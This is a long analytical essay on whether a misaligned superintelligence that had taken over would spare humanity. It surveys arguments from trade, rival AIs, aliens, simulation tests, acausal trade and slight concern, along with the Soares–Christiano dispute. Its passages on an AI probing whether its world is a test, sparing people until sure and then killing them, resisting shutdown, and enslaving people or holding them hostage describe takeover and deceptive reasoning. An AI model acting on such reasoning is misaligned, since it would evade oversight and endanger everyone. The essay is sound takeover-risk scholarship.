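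Suppose there is some chance that living humans would one day bring the AI a thousandth of everything it could ever own. Sparing them would be worth a month's delay if that chance were at least one in 60 million, and a year's delay if it were at least one in 5 million. A young superintelligence might well be unable to rule out chances that small.

But the calculation should count only uses that an archive of scans and stored cells couldn't serve. If the archive would work just as well in 999 cases out of 1,000, the chance that humans prove useful at all would have to be a thousand times higher, or about one in 60,000, to justify a month's delay. The AI could also preserve the option by keeping a small group of people in a shelter, or the means to grow new humans from stored cells.

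Museum collections show why an AI might keep an archive. People who collected birds' eggs in the nineteenth century couldn't have known that scientists would later measure the shells to study the effects of the pesticide DDT. The eggs didn't have to hatch to be useful for this. An AI might likewise find an unexpected use for human remains without needing any humans to be alive.

An archive of scanned people might leave out details that matter. To find out, the AI could revive a few of them and compare them with the originals, so it would need living humans until it had finished checking. If the copies passed every test, it would no longer need to learn from the originals.

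## Would other powerful minds, real or suspected, give it a reason to spare humans?

An AI that wanted nothing from humans might still spare them because of how other powerful minds might respond. In Vanderschraaf's model, able people help the vulnerable because those who don't would lose the help of other able people. A superintelligence could be in the same position if it had peers, such as another AI or an alien civilisation, that cared how it treated humans. Even suspecting that such peers existed might be enough.

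### Rival AIs and the rules of property

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity, which Chakrabarti (2025) revised. Both versions argue that powerful AIs may want to trade with one another, and that trade works better when everyone respects property. An AI that killed humans and took their land would show other AIs that it might rob them too. Chakrabarti concedes that the argument gives an AI no reason for restraint if it is certain it will never have a rival.

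Even a slight loss of other AIs' trust would be enough to outweigh the gain from killing humans. If an AI expects a tenth of everything it will ever own to come from deals with other AIs, and killing humans would lower the chance of those deals by one in a million, it would lose a ten-millionth of everything on average. Christiano estimates that an AI would gain at most a billionth by killing humans, which is a hundred times less.

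Harming humans might not make other AIs trust a superintelligence less, because they could see that it harmed only those who couldn't retaliate. People sign contracts with butchers without fearing for their lives, because they know that butchers treat customers and cattle differently.

Other AIs would have more reason to worry if they might one day be helpless themselves. If two equal AIs each had an even chance of falling far behind, both might want a rule that the strong spare the weak, and an AI's treatment of humans might be the best evidence of whether it would keep that rule. But the AIs could write the rule to protect only AIs, just as the able people in Vanderschraaf's model would do better by helping only one another. And if they could inspect each other's code, they wouldn't need to look at how each treats humans.

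A reply in the discussion of the letter *An appeal to AI superintelligence* also questions whether an AI would need markets. An AI that runs as one network of machines pays no wages to its own drones, and it has no use for money if nobody will trade with it.

A market could protect humans directly if every agent had to obey it. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea to an AI that wants endless paperclips, using a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Each participant reports how much it would gain or lose from each possible action. The mechanism picks the action with the highest total and charges each participant for whatever the others lose because of its report. Suppose a new paperclip plant is worth 10 to the AI and would do humans 50 worth of harm. The plant isn't built, because the total is negative. If the AI reported 60 instead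 of 10, it would get the plant but have to pay 50 for something worth 10.

This still requires somebody strong enough to make the AI pay. Humans would also need to be able to pay what they bid. If they owned only things worth 5 to the AI, and the mechanism excluded bids they couldn't pay, the plant would go ahead. Rival AIs might enforce such a market for their own benefit, but they would have to choose to let humans take part.

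The letter also mentions dangers that the AI might not see. Another AI that shares human values could be in hiding, or a designer could have planted code that harms the AI if it turns on people. The letter compares this to troops who pretend to retreat so that the enemy attacks carelessly. If killing humans would gain the AI a billionth of everything, sparing them is the better choice as long as killing them carries more than a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the AI. But the AI would have to weigh this risk against the chance that surviving humans would build a rival, and the two chances might be equally small.

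### An AI that can't control its delegates

The economist Joshua Gans thinks an AI might avoid seizing power because doing so would require it to trust other AIs. His paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If the strongest agent in this economy is an AI that always wants more paperclips, it takes everything.

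A new AI would start at the bottom of this order and have to use resources to become stronger. Each time it passed somebody, it could take what they had. If every step up used 3 units of resources and brought in 5, it would climb to the top. If one step used 6 and still brought in 5, it would stop before that step, and the people above it would keep their property.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the first AI and would use the same resources for a different goal. The first AI would lose its paperclips, just as humans fear losing everything to the first AI, so it would never switch the specialist on. It could still safely switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because it could withhold resources from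 them. Without the power specialist, it would get everything it used through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't leave humans worse off.

Even if the AI designed a specialist that wanted only to serve it, Gans argues, the specialist could never be sure its work was finished. It would keep gathering power in case its maker needed more, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. He accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent, or can bind its improved self to its old goals, but he leaves open whether either is possible. In a shorter column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, he adds that humans might build an AI whose goal is power from the start.

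Salib (2023) similarly argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that improved AIs would threaten the originals as smarter AIs threaten humans. Writing for Lawfare, Salib says this holds unless somebody makes a major breakthrough in aligning AIs with their makers' goals, but a superintelligence might make that breakthrough itself.

According to Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), the AI would have to be 100 percent certain that it could control what it built. That seems far too strict. A commenter in a discussion of Gans's column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, points out that an AI that values every paperclip equally would accept very poor odds. If it could make a billion paperclips in a factory and 10³⁰ by taking over the universe, it would risk building a powerful specialist if its chance of keeping control were better than one in 10²¹.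 The same commenter thinks an AI could copy the code for its own goal into its successor. Another replies that the goal may not be a separate piece of code that the AI could copy.

An AI that mainly wanted to survive would have more reason to hesitate before making itself stronger, since no number of paperclips would make up for its destruction. But even a sound version of this argument only explains why an AI might stay weak. An AI with its own factories and defences is already strong, so it has either solved the control problem or taken the risk and succeeded.

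A superintelligence might again face powerful minds it couldn't control when it settled other stars. A colony 1,000 light years away would get orders a thousand years late, and its goals could drift in the meantime. Chakrabarti suggests that sparing humans could help establish a norm that agents don't destroy their makers. A colony would have some reason to follow this norm, because it would later create agents that it couldn't control either.

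If sparing humans lowered the risk of a ruinous colony rebellion by more than one in a billion, it would be worth a billionth of the AI's resources. But the AI could build a norm of sparing one's creators into its colonies without following it. A colony that broke the norm would suffer only if its own creations found out and copied it. So sparing humans would have to influence the colonies by example, and it isn't clear why minds the AI had designed would care about that example.

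### Alien observers and alien buyers

Aliens might punish an AI for killing its makers. Chakrabarti notes that they could be watching Earth already or have picked up its radio signals. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes using equipment such as NASA's Deep Space Network to warn them that humans may soon build a paperclip maximiser. It suggests aiming at distant stars first, because nearby aliens probably know about us already and distant ones would gain more from the warning.

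Aliens would probably worry most about their own stars, so an AI that spared humans but took every other planet it could reach wouldn't reassure them. They might also be too far away to do anything. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) reasons that civilisations that expand through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise one would already have taken over Earth. That would give an AI tens of millions of years to prepare before it met them.

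Aliens might also pay for humans. Soares, who doubts most of the arguments in this section, finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that aliens might want humans even if the AI doesn't, because there could be many alien civilisations and only some would have to care.

Brain scans are easy to store, so even a tiny chance of trading them to aliens might persuade an AI to make them. But it could then kill the people it had scanned, unless it expected aliens to offer more for living people than for scans. Suppose the AI gives up a billionth of its resources by sparing humans and has a one in a hundred chance of meeting interested aliens. Their offer for living people would have to exceed their offer for scans by at least a ten-millionth of the AI's resources. Aliens who collected rare minds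 might be just as happy with scans. Others might offer more for living people if they thought that scanning people and killing them was murder, or if they wanted to discourage other AIs from killing their makers.

### Messages to an AI that suspects a test

An AI could worry about what other powerful minds would do even if it had never met them. It might suspect that it was in a simulation built to test how an AI behaves when it believes it has won. Because it couldn't be sure its victory was real, it might spare humans as a precaution.

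Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, credits the most explicit early version of this idea to Rolf Nelson. In 2007, Nelson publicly promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, he would ask it to recreate the dangerous AIs that might have arisen instead and place them in simulated worlds. The friendly AI would then turn off any that destroyed humanity there. A dangerous AI in the real world wouldn't know whether it was one of these copies. Turchin objects that the AI might doubt that humans would ever have a friendly AI, or that the friendly AI could reconstruct it.

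Turchin addresses his own message directly to the AI. He expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read what humans have written about AI, and he hopes to reach it when it is beyond human level but not yet a superintelligence. He gives around forty reasons to spare people. Many have only a small chance of being right, but he thinks they are persuasive together. He asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on acting as a benevolent AI would. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, this would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. He guesses that publishing the message improves humanity's chances of survival by roughly one percent.

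Turchin's reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything they would give up. One objection is that a sensible agent ignores unlikely promises of huge rewards, since otherwise anyone could exploit it by making them. Turchin answers that the chance of being in a simulation isn't small, and may be above one half. Another objection is that unlikely reasons to kill humans might cancel out the unlikely reasons to spare them. He replies that the two choices aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can change its mind later.

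When Turchin posted a version of the message in 2017, a reader objected that arguments from someone so eager to survive are weak evidence. Turchin replied that offers are different. If he offers an AI ten paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live gives the AI a reason to expect him to hand them over. The reader said he might be lying. Even if he meant it at the time, he would have less reason to keep his promise once he was safe.

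### Matolcsi's offer

David Matolcsi's proposal is more precise about what the AI should do and what it would get. Suppose humans somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their values and then settle much of the universe. They would use some of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI took over one of these societies, the humans running the simulation would watch what it did next.

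To pass, the AI would have to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people free on Earth, and change its own code so that it would never harm them. It would have to do this before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. The humans running the test would then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every person it killed while taking over. If it kept people only as uploads, it would get two planets. An AI that failed might get a computer to run on, but nothing more.

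Whether the AI should accept depends on the chance *p* that it is in such a test, the reward *r* for passing, and the amount *g* it gives up by sparing humans if its world is real. If it spares humans, it gains *r* with probability *p* and loses *g* with probability 1 − *p*, so it should accept when *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *g*. If *g* is a billionth of all resources and *r* is a millionth, *p* must be more than about one in a thousand.

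| What the AI gives up if its world is real | Reward for passing | Chance of a test must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | Ten planets | 1 in 11 |
| A billionth of everything | A millionth of everything | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A hundred-millionth of everything | A millionth of everything | about 1 in 100 |
| A sixth of everything (a month's pause in a race with an equal AI) | A millionth of everything | 99.9994% |

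An AI racing a rival would therefore ignore almost any such offer.

Successful humans can raise *p* by running more tests, but this gives an AI more reason to spare humans only if the total reward across the tests also rises. Suppose a fraction *q* of civilisations like ours keep control of their AIs and run *N* tests each, while every other civilisation suffers one real takeover. An AI that has just taken over would then put its chance of being in a test at *qN*/(*qN* + 1 − *q*). By the condition above, sparing humans is worthwhile when *q* × *N* × *r* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *g*. *N* and *r* appear only as a product, which is the total reward each successful civilisation gives. A million tests with a small reward are worth the same to a paperclip maximiser as one test with a reward a million times as large.

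If one civilisation in a hundred succeeds and *g* is a billionth, each successful one has to give away about a ten-millionth of its resources. If only one in a billion succeeds, it would have to give away all of them.

Matolcsi still wants to run many tests, because a real AI may not reason like an ideal paperclip maximiser. If it cares mainly about its own survival, it will care a great deal about how likely it is to be in a test. He would also ask such an AI to do more than spare people. The testers would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human values. They would give it a one-half chance of survival if it only spared people, and at most a one-quarter chance if it harmed them.

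### Would the AI take the offer?

One difficulty is that somebody could build a test that rewards killing humans. Soares asks why simulators should reward kindness to humans rather than skill at making paperclips or building giant gold obelisks. If some tests reward sparing humans and others give an equal reward for killing them, only the difference between their probabilities matters. With the same figures as before, an AI has reason to spare humans only if the probability of the first kind of test exceeds that of the second by about one in a thousand. Matolcsi thinks it would, because the descendants of a species like ours have an obvious interest in simulating this moment in history.

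A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suggests that an AI that had really won could run simulations in which young AIs were rewarded for ignoring humans. This might influence an AI that cared only about its own survival, and Matolcsi admits that he doesn't know what such an AI would do. But it shouldn't influence a paperclip maximiser. The reward would be paperclips that the winner was going to make anyway, so the young AI couldn't increase the total by ignoring humans.

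The AI might also be able to tell that its world was real. Soares points out that the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. An AI could test for that power with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers. This is a good argument against simulations humans could run today. But Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies, and if nothing else worked, they could use a real planet surrounded by fake stars.

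A cautious AI could spare humans at first, grow until it was sure its world was real, and then kill them. Matolcsi tries to prevent this by requiring the AI to commit early to sparing them. He would also treat any attempt to find out whether the world was real as a failure.

Even without that rule, an AI that waited would gain very little by killing people later. Sparing humans sets it back mainly by delaying it early on, while its industry is still confined to Earth. Once it has spread to other stars, that time is already lost, and killing humans would gain it only a planet and some sunlight. Matolcsi accepts that the delay matters more than the planet. If aliens are expanding towards the AI, he thinks a year's delay could lose it as much as one part in a hundred million of what it would otherwise get. He would have the testers find out how much each AI expected to lose and give it considerably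 more than that.

The AI might refuse on principle. Giving in to threats invites more of them, so Soares expects a superintelligence to ignore anyone who threatens to make its life worse unless it obeys. Matolcsi agrees that threats would be wrong and might not work. He says he is making an offer, because most AIs would be glad that somebody had created more copies of them, and even those that fail could be left running on a computer. That seems right for an AI offered ten extra planets, but less convincing for one that wants to survive and has a three in four chance of being turned off if it harms people. Matolcsi would say that this AI is still better off than if nobody had created it, but the AI might disagree.

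Some AIs might dismiss the idea. Matolcsi imagines one that won't give up a planet it can see for a reward from unseen simulators. He thinks such an AI would be unlikely to manage a takeover, but he notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take such an argument seriously.

A commenter on *Alignment by default* points out that a tiny chance of being in a test could matter less to an AI than the tiny chance that humans would fight back, or that a supernova would destroy it if it expanded too slowly. The commenter adds that these other risks shrink if the AI can take complete control quickly. An AI that neither needs nor fears anybody might therefore be more willing than a weaker AI to spare humans because of a possible test.

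### Who would pay?

The offer is worth nothing if successful humans don't keep it, and Matolcsi worries that they won't. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he knows, so he would gladly give up ten planets to save one. A million years after a safe outcome, he might feel differently. The trade would also look bad to a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total welfare, because ten planets could hold more happy people than one. Matolcsi wants to promise now so that his later self will feel bound.

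Several readers doubted that he could. One said that nothing we do today could bind people after superintelligence arrives, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. The reader answered that small sums seem unimportant to rich people now because they run out of good uses for money, which might not be true of people who could always create more happy lives. Another reader thought Matolcsi shouldn't commit himself at all, because such deals could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands.

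A high enough chance of a reward is sufficient for an AI, even without a binding promise. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the testers will give the reward, the reward is worth half as much to it. With a reward of a millionth and a loss of a billionth, it would then need about a one in 500 chance of being in a test, rather than one in 1,000, to have reason to spare humans. A few rich and sentimental people might be enough to provide the reward. Matolcsi hopes for a future in which people still disagree and can spend their own resources as they like.

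Some AIs would want things that no decent person would agree to give them. If an AI loved fox-hunting, Matolcsi would offer it thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten with real ones. But an AI might want something so cruel that he could find no acceptable substitute, and it would then have no reason to spare anyone.

### Cooperating with agents it will never meet

The same bargain could work without simulations. Suppose humans in one part of reality would give up some planets to save people elsewhere, and an AI elsewhere would spare its humans in return for more paperclips. If each can predict what the other will do, both can do their part without communicating. Cooperation between agents that never interact is called acausal trade. Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of it but thinks simulations make it easier to reason about.

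The possibility of being tested in a simulation can also influence an AI that would reject acausal trade. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action will bring about. It would ignore an agreement with somebody it could never affect, but it can still respond to a possible test, because if it is in one, its behaviour causes the testers to reward it.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory also considers what its choice is evidence of. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual taking gives each 1, and a lone taker gets 3 while the other gets 0. If two copies of an AI play it, a causal reasoner takes, because its choice can't change what the other copy does. An evidential reasoner takes into account that the other copy will probably make the same choice. If the copies' choices match 90 percent of the time,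 it can expect 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by taking.

With these payoffs, the other party must be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the AI does. Agents can be much less similar when one can help another by giving up very little. Suppose sparing humans would use a billionth of an AI's resources and would be evidence that a distant civilisation was one percentage point more likely to spend a millionth of its own equally large resources on paperclips. The AI's expected gain would be ten times its loss.

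In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld developed this into a general argument, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. Each would do better if they all gave some weight to one another's goals. An agent that decides to do so has evidence that the others are deciding the same. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* argues that even slight evidence about each distant agent adds up when there are many agents.

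A larger universe would also multiply the losses. If an AI's choice is evidence about many distant civilisations, it is also evidence about many AIs like itself, each of which would give up a billionth. The balance depends on how many agents of each kind there are and how similarly they reason, just as it depended on *q* with the tests. The AI would be most like other AIs that had taken over, but it would gain no paperclips from their mercy. Its choice would need to be evidence about civilisations that value people like us, and those civilisations may reason quite differently.

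It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would reason evidentially. One commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* doesn't think causal decision theory should be given up just because some people dislike its advice in thought experiments. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if acausal reasoning is best by its own standard, agents who use it won't necessarily gain more resources than others.

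Training could also make an AI more or less open to acausal trade. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that rewarding the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 in such games made it more favourable to causal decision theory. Developers who trained a superintelligence this way might unintentionally make it less open to acausal trade.

Christiano thinks these arguments are quite strong when only a tiny share of resources is at stake. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says humans would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, for example by running simulated tests. He also thinks evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a great deal to an evolved civilisation. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at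 it closely.

### Soares's case and what remains in dispute

Soares replies most fully in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, where he argues against people who expect an AI to be friendly because it uses an advanced decision theory. Under these theories, an agent should cooperate when the other party's choice depends on its own. If the other party is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the agent should take what it can, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does.

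Soares thinks humans who build an AI they don't understand are like the rock. They might hope it will give them half the universe in return for building it. But they can't tell an AI that would keep this bargain from one that wouldn't, so they would build either, and an AI that breaks the bargain gets twice as much. If they could read an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference, they could probably use the same skill to build one that cared about them.

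Matolcsi accepts most of this. In his version, humans elsewhere, with superintelligent help, could watch what the AI did and reward it only if it behaved well, so his offer does depend on the AI's choice. He isn't asking for half the universe, and he doesn't expect the AI's builders to enforce the deal. When the two men debated it, they disagreed mainly about how many such humans would offer rewards and what they would want in return.

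On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches, so people much like us may succeed in some of them. Soares began by arguing that such branches might be extremely rare. Our giving humanity a 20 percent chance doesn't mean that a fifth of all branches succeed, because we may not know whether the problem is so easy that nearly every branch solves it or so hard that nearly every branch fails. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. At those odds, Soares argued, the survivors could give up everything they had and still struggle to buy even one star for the people in the other branches.

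Matolcsi replied that history is less fixed than this. A commenter supported him by arguing that if Soares was born only by chance, and his work makes humanity's survival even one ten-billionth more likely, then a single coin toss decades ago changed humanity's chances by far more than one part in 4 × 10²². The commenter concluded that the share of branches that succeed can't be that small. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they started fifty years ago, but doubted that they would be enough for people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching.

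The earlier a branch separated from ours, the better its chances of success may be, but the less reason its people have to save us in particular. They would also have many other lost civilisations to consider. Soares at first objected that they would waste most of their resources simulating AIs that had never existed, but he withdrew this objection after further discussion. Successful civilisations could look for real planets in their own territory where life had evolved, and wait until the inhabitants were about to build a dangerous AI. An AI on such a planet would have good reason to take their offer seriously.

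Soares still thinks this is an ordinary sale to aliens, who don't need to hide. The watchers could reveal themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers a second star, instead of hiding and then giving the AI two stars for leaving its makers one. The AI would only have to keep its makers, or records of them, in case a buyer turned up. Soares concedes that some aliens might buy us because they felt bound by such a bargain, but he expects others to have their own purposes.

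He also thinks humans would have to compete with other offers. An AI on another doomed planet might offer to make two planets' worth of paperclips if our AI made one planet's worth of staples. But our AI could accept that offer and still spare Earth, as long as it gained from both. Competition would hurt humans mainly if the minds making offers had limited resources and preferred to use them for something else.

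The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Soares has never claimed to be highly confident that humans won't end up in an alien zoo, or with a spare asteroid or even a star. Matolcsi and Christiano don't think decision theory will win humans a large part of the universe. They differ over whether anyone would offer enough in trade for living humans to be left on their own planet, when scans would be much easier to supply. They also differ over what to call the result. Soares counts it as death if an AI destroys people's bodies and sells their brain-states, even if somebody later revives them. Matolcsi thinks a deal is likely enough that people should stop saying there is a more than 80 percent chance that an AI will kill literally everyone.

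Today's humans can do little to improve the terms. Matolcsi believes our willingness to give up resources is evidence that people elsewhere would do the same, so in a sense our decision helps to save us. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Even if the child means it, he deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue.

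A deal also wouldn't protect people while the AI was still fighting for control. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. Matolcsi expects an AI that accepted his offer to avoid pointless killing, because it would lose part of its reward for each death. He doesn't think it would bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but he thinks losing part of its ten-planet reward wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to ruling the world.

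## Would a reason to keep humans be a reason to treat them well?

Most selfish reasons to keep humans require much less than a free humanity. For example, an AI could store brain scans in case aliens want to buy them, without keeping a single person alive. It might instead keep a small sample of people, a larger population in a guarded reserve, or a workforce.

| What the AI gets from humans | The least that would do |
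|---|---|
| Something to sell to curious aliens | Stored scans |
| Records of how a civilisation arose | Stored scans and cells |
| A chance of uses it hasn't thought of | Scans, or a small sample of people |
| Independent criticism | A few hundred people who can say what they think |
| Its makers' forgiveness | A few thousand particular people, free to refuse |
| A reputation for sparing the weak | A reserve |
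| Work, or a share of what people produce | A workforce |
| A reward from whoever is testing it | Whatever the tester demands |

Only the tester might insist that humans be free, as Matolcsi would. The AI would then treat people well because someone who cared about them required it.

One critic of the open letter by Miller and colleagues argues that many of its reasons favour keeping only a few humans. People can conserve three-toed sloths by keeping a few thousand of them, not a billion. An AI could likewise keep a few thousand humans to study the species, to do any task that turned out to need a conscious mind, and in case it had overlooked a use for them. The critic suggests that the AI could house them in a space station, where it could cut off life support or release sedatives if they caused trouble. If it kept 8,000 people out of 8 billion, each of us would have a one in a million chance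 of being among them.

The critic also thinks people on Earth would be dangerous, because machines depend on long supply chains that people could sabotage, while people need little beyond water, shelter and food. This argument is less convincing, because a superintelligence could guard everyone on Earth using very little energy.

Once the AI had decided to keep people alive, treating them well would require it to give up almost nothing more. In comments on his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that even leaving Earth intact, instead of moving everyone into shelters, would probably delay an AI by less than a year. The AI would lose far less by giving the survivors one star than by accepting any such delay. But if keeping humans in a shelter already gets the AI everything it wants from them, it has no reason to give them a star.

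### Enslavement

An AI that still had a use for human labour might force people to work. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, an earlier version of his paper on the AI that wants zinc, Thompson (2025) applies the same reasoning to slavery as to taxation. He expects a patient AI to provide food, healthcare and education if doing so increases what it can extract over time. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

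A reason to keep humans would still allow any cruelty that benefits the keeper. Slave owners beat people to make them work faster. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, partly because owners feared revolts. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths outnumbered births for generations, and owners bought new captives to replace the dead.

Suppose a well-treated worker brings in 10 a year for 30 years, and an overworked one brings in 14 a year for 7 years. If the owner replaces everyone who dies, overworking people is more profitable whenever a replacement costs less than about 36, even for an owner who values future income as much as present income. An AI might be able to raise new workers for less than that. If it expected machines to take over the work within seven years, it would have no economic reason to protect anyone's health beyond then.

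Thompson's argument also gives an AI no reason to protect people who are too old or ill to work. And it holds only if suffering lowers output, but an AI that could rewrite brains might make miserable people work as hard as contented ones.

Farm animals show that a species can be useful and secure while its members live badly. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them and their eggs. Yet in much of the world, hatcheries kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds soon after they hatch, often by shredding them alive, because nobody has a use for them.

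Being kept for use could therefore be worse for humans than extinction. If extinction counts as zero and captivity would be nine times as bad as a good life would be good, humans should want a superintelligence to have a reason to keep them only if that reason is more than nine times as likely to lead to the good life as to captivity.

A self-sufficient AI would have little reason to enslave people, but it might hold them hostage. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says AIs are unlikely to want to hurt people, but that one might do so as a threat, which would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. If powerful aliens cared about humans, an AI could demand something from them in exchange for not torturing people. The aliens' concern would then give the AI a reason both to keep people alive and to mistreat them.

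### When a substitute appears

An AI that keeps humans only as a means to something else will stop keeping them when it finds a better means. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares say people commonly overlook this, for example by arguing that an AI with a taste for beauty would keep humans to make art. They say xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the same mistake in hoping that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value humans for producing truths and being interesting.

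The AI would also have a motive to look for a substitute for humans. Suppose that using humans for some purpose leaves it 1 unit worse off each year than using a machine would. With a discount factor of 0.99, ending that loss for good is worth 100 units, so the AI would put up to 100 units into inventing the machine. With a factor of 0.999, it would put in up to 1,000, so here too a more patient AI has more reason to replace humans.

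If the AI has a 2 percent chance each year of finding a substitute, its reason for keeping humans has about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. Having many reasons helps only for a while. With ten independent, equally fragile reasons, the chance that at least one remains is 76 percent after one century but only about 2 percent after three.

An agent that cares about humans for their own sake has no motive to replace them, and it would tend to protect that concern as it would any other final goal. Much of the dispute about human survival is therefore about whether an AI might care about us even very slightly.

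### Christiano's case for slight concern

Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up caring a little about humans, and that this would be enough. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

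In a 2023 debate with Soares, he estimated that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to helping weak creatures get what they want. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

Yudkowsky replies that human kindness had particular causes, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would probably have their own causes of kindness. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for being helpful. Christiano concedes that kindness might not survive if developers kept training a very capable AI on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

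Christiano also expects an AI's values to be messy, which would give concern for humans more chances to appear. Suppose those values have 1,000 parts, each with a one in a thousand chance of including some concern for the weak. If the parts form independently, the chance that at least one includes it is about 63 percent. If they all depend on the same chance event in training, it is only one in a thousand. Christiano's case is strong if the true chance is anywhere near 63 percent.

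How an AI weighs its concern for humans matters as much as whether it has any. A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human death, gains 10 for each star humans use, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to save 8 billion people, but would never give them a star to use. A month's delay would lose it about 6 billion stars, so it would wait less than an hour to save everyone.

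An AI that set aside a billionth of whatever it owned for humans could wait about five years without giving up more than that share. Greenblatt thinks setting aside a share like this is a natural way to care slightly about humans. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes thought it absurd to expect an advanced mind to ignore how much it could do with a billionth. Greenblatt answered that an advanced mind needn't value every extra star as much as the last, or care only about how matter ends up arranged.

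### Soares's replies

Soares thinks slight concern is so hard to instil mainly because an AI could care about what weak creatures want in many different ways. It might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people came out alive and well. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out what kind of help humans would endorse, but he doubts that it would care about giving that kind.

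He isn't sure humans are kind in Christiano's sense either. He guesses that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship before we would just give it what it wanted. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that people who decided to preserve nature might also end the suffering of wild animals and change other things to their taste. An AI that preserved humanity in this way would produce only an altered version of us.

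In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig die out unnoticed. Many people would gladly change the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals from the inside. An AI might likewise want to change some human states of mind, and breed people without music or loneliness.

Christiano replies that most people who wanted to help weaker creatures would ask them first, and would try something else if the creatures hated the idea. People wouldn't need a theory of the creatures' deepest wishes to learn that the creatures didn't want to die. Soares says he worries more about creatures who agree to each step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

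Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, doubts that a mind would still be concerned for existing people after much reflection. It might see no reason to favour them over all the others it could create. If it cared about humans, it might care most about some idealised version of them. He speculates that for a language model, this could be a mind better than any person at producing internet text. Christiano doesn't think longer reflection would make humans give up nearly all their kindness to existing creatures.

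Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about survival, since an AI that cares at all about what people want would easily notice that they want to live. The debate moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. But Soares's objection is a serious reason to doubt that people would be free, because an AI could care about humans and still prefer to improve them.

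A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might learn a general respect for others' boundaries. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone. That would protect people's freedom better than a wish to help them, though it might leave them only a small part of the universe.

### Testing for concern in current models

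Economists use the dictator game to test concern for people who can't retaliate. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has to accept the decision. Human players often give some away, even to strangers.

If a language model did the same, that would show that its training had produced generous answers, but not why. The model might care about the other player, or it might have learned that graders approve of sharing. The model also gives up nothing by sharing imaginary money, whereas a self-sufficient AI would be sharing land and sunlight it could use, and would no longer have anyone grading it.

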